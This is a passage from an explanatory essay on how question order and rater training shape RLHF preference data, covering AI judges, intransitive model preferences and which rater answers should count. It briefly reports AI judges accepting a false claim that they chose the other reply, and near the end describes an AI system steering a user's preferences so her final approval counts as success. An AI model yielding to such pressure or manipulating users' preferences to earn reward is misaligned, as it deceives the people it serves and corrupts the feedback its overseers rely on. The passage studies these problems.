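Shuffling also wouldn't stop raters' standards from shifting between rounds, because all the raters see the same kind of reply whatever the order. Suppose the first round of comparisons makes a model slightly warmer, and its new replies fill the second round. Raters who get used to them may start to find a plain reply cold, so the next model becomes warmer still. Wu mentions this possibility but didn't test it. To check for it, a developer could ask new raters in each round to judge the same set of old pairs before they see anything else, then compare their answers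 with those of experienced raters.

### Training people to fit the model

Developers can also change how people answer instead of improving the model that predicts their answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of getting people to answer as a chosen preference model predicts. The first was to give people the information needed to apply the model. This was only a proof of concept, because it required knowing the reward function that RLHF is supposed to discover. The second was to train people to follow a particular model, and the third was to change the question. Changing the question moved answers towards the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models and settings.

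These results are evidence that instructions and wording can change people's answers. They don't show that the order of comparisons can change them too. Nor do they show that anyone came to want something different, since a trained rater may just be applying the rule she learned.

Training annotators could reduce order effects by making the criterion clear. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, supportive or practical. If the instructions don't specify which, the previous question might determine which meaning an annotator uses.

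The examples used to train raters are the first comparisons they see. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites a 2019 project in which the researchers explained the task partly through about 100 comparisons of their own. Such examples could bias every rater in the same direction, as a shared practice question could in a survey.

### AI judges and fresh contexts

Developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of people. Unlike a human rater, a model can judge each comparison in a new conversation, with no record of earlier questions or answers. When it does, the order of the questions can't affect its judgments, because its parameters also stay the same from one question to the next.

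A judge can still learn an order effect from human raters. If most raters saw questions about grief first and came to favour warm replies, a judge trained on their answers may favour warm replies in every fresh context. Checking the judge against the same raters wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge and the raters would agree.

A fresh context also doesn't guarantee a single stable preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven language models to choose between pairs of items. When asked which of two people a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

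Chawla and colleagues tested whether noise around a single ranking could explain such cycles. If a language model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time under standard noise models. The language models broke this rule too often for noise to explain the cycles, even when the wording and position of the options stayed the same.

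Mixtures of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. On the runaway car task, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers fitted a mixture equivalent to about five equally common rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's fitted just one. A developer who asks a judge about each pair only once could therefore be collecting answers that reflect different rankings.

Putting several items in the same context also changes the judgments. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked language models to rate how it would feel to win or lose various sums of money. They tested two models with each sum in a separate prompt, with the model's earlier ratings included in the prompt, and with all the sums listed together. They fitted a curve in which the strength of the rating is proportional to the sum raised to a power ρ.

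When the model rated each sum in a separate prompt, ρ was about 0.2, so a prize ten times as large raised the rating by a factor of only about 1.6. When it could see its earlier ratings, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.56. When all the sums appeared together, ρ was about 0.9 or higher, and a tenfold larger prize got a rating roughly eight times as high. Earlier ratings can therefore influence a model's later ones, although this study didn't compare AI replies or give groups different sequences. A fresh context removes that influence, but it also removes comparisons that might have helped the judge use the scale more evenly.

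Wu's tests of 15 AI judges suggest another reason to start a new conversation for each comparison. Each judge compared two replies, and Wu then calmly told it in the same conversation that it had picked the other one. Nine judges accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer gave a choice without reasons. These judges are older models, so newer ones may behave differently.

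### Which answers should count

Suppose a developer finds a real order effect when raters compare two replies to a user's weak business plan, one encouraging and one blunt. In this invented example, 55% of raters prefer the encouraging reply when they see this pair first. The share is 65% after questions about grief and 45% after questions about factual errors, and these two shares also average 55%. When raters later see both of their own answers and say which one they stand by, 40% choose the encouraging reply. The majority therefore prefers the encouraging reply if the developer counts first answers or the average, but the blunt reply if the developer counts the answers raters stand by.

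Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can have, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. He uses these roles to decide how developers should choose, instruct and check raters and combine their answers, but the roles are also useful for thinking about question order.

Under extension, raters apply the developers' judgments to cases the developers have no time to assess. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 work on InstructGPT as aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The best order is whichever one makes raters match the developers most closely. The answer a rater settles on after many examples may be better than a first impression, even if the examples created the preference. The developers should still check that their own answers don't depend on order.

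Raters can also provide evidence about facts, such as whether a reply gives the correct dose of a medicine. If starting with easy cases makes raters more accurate, the developer should use that order and count the later answers, because averaging them with less accurate early answers would only add errors.

When developers want to know what a community thinks, for example about offensive language, there is a stronger case for relying on raters' first answers. A user may see one offensive reply in a week, whereas a rater who has just read 50 may have become harder to shock. Asking many people a few questions each would measure the community's views better than asking a few people hundreds. Coyne recommends keeping the percentage of people who object instead of reducing it to a majority verdict, because the disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn.

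When raters have the role of authority, a representative group decides how the system should behave, for instance on a politically controversial question. A developer who chooses the order of the questions could influence a decision that is supposed to be the group's. Coyne argues that correcting raters with worked examples or overruling them is incompatible with this role, and the same objection would apply to choosing an order to get a particular result. Random orders would prevent the developer from favouring one side. But a group with this much responsibility should probably also have time to discuss the options and reconsider, so the answers it gives after doing so should count.

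A rater may still be torn after reflecting on both of her answers, like the people in Kahneman's public health example. Forcing her to pick one would train the reward model on a preference she doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting people say that they are unsure.

A developer can also judge an answer by how the rater reached it. John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade took this approach in *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (1999), which proposed a "building code" for surveys in which people construct their values as they answer. For the business plan, such a rule might require every rater to consider both the user's feelings and the plan's faults before comparing the replies. The previous question would then have less influence over which of these a rater remembered. The developer would still have to decide which considerations to require.

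In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target of alignment. They argue that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. If the standard for a business adviser is to point out serious risks, a rater can check whether a reply does so without deciding which reply she likes more. Order could still affect the discussions in which people agree on the standard.

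The choice matters most when the AI system can influence what people want. A system rewarded for satisfying the preferences people have at the end of a conversation may favour questions that make those preferences easier to satisfy. A system like the one that questioned Nora could move her towards wanting whichever flat was available, and her final approval would count as success. Rewarding the system only for meeting her original preferences would discourage this, but it would also ignore anything she had learned about what she needed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the system's goal when preferences can change. They found that each either risked encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious.
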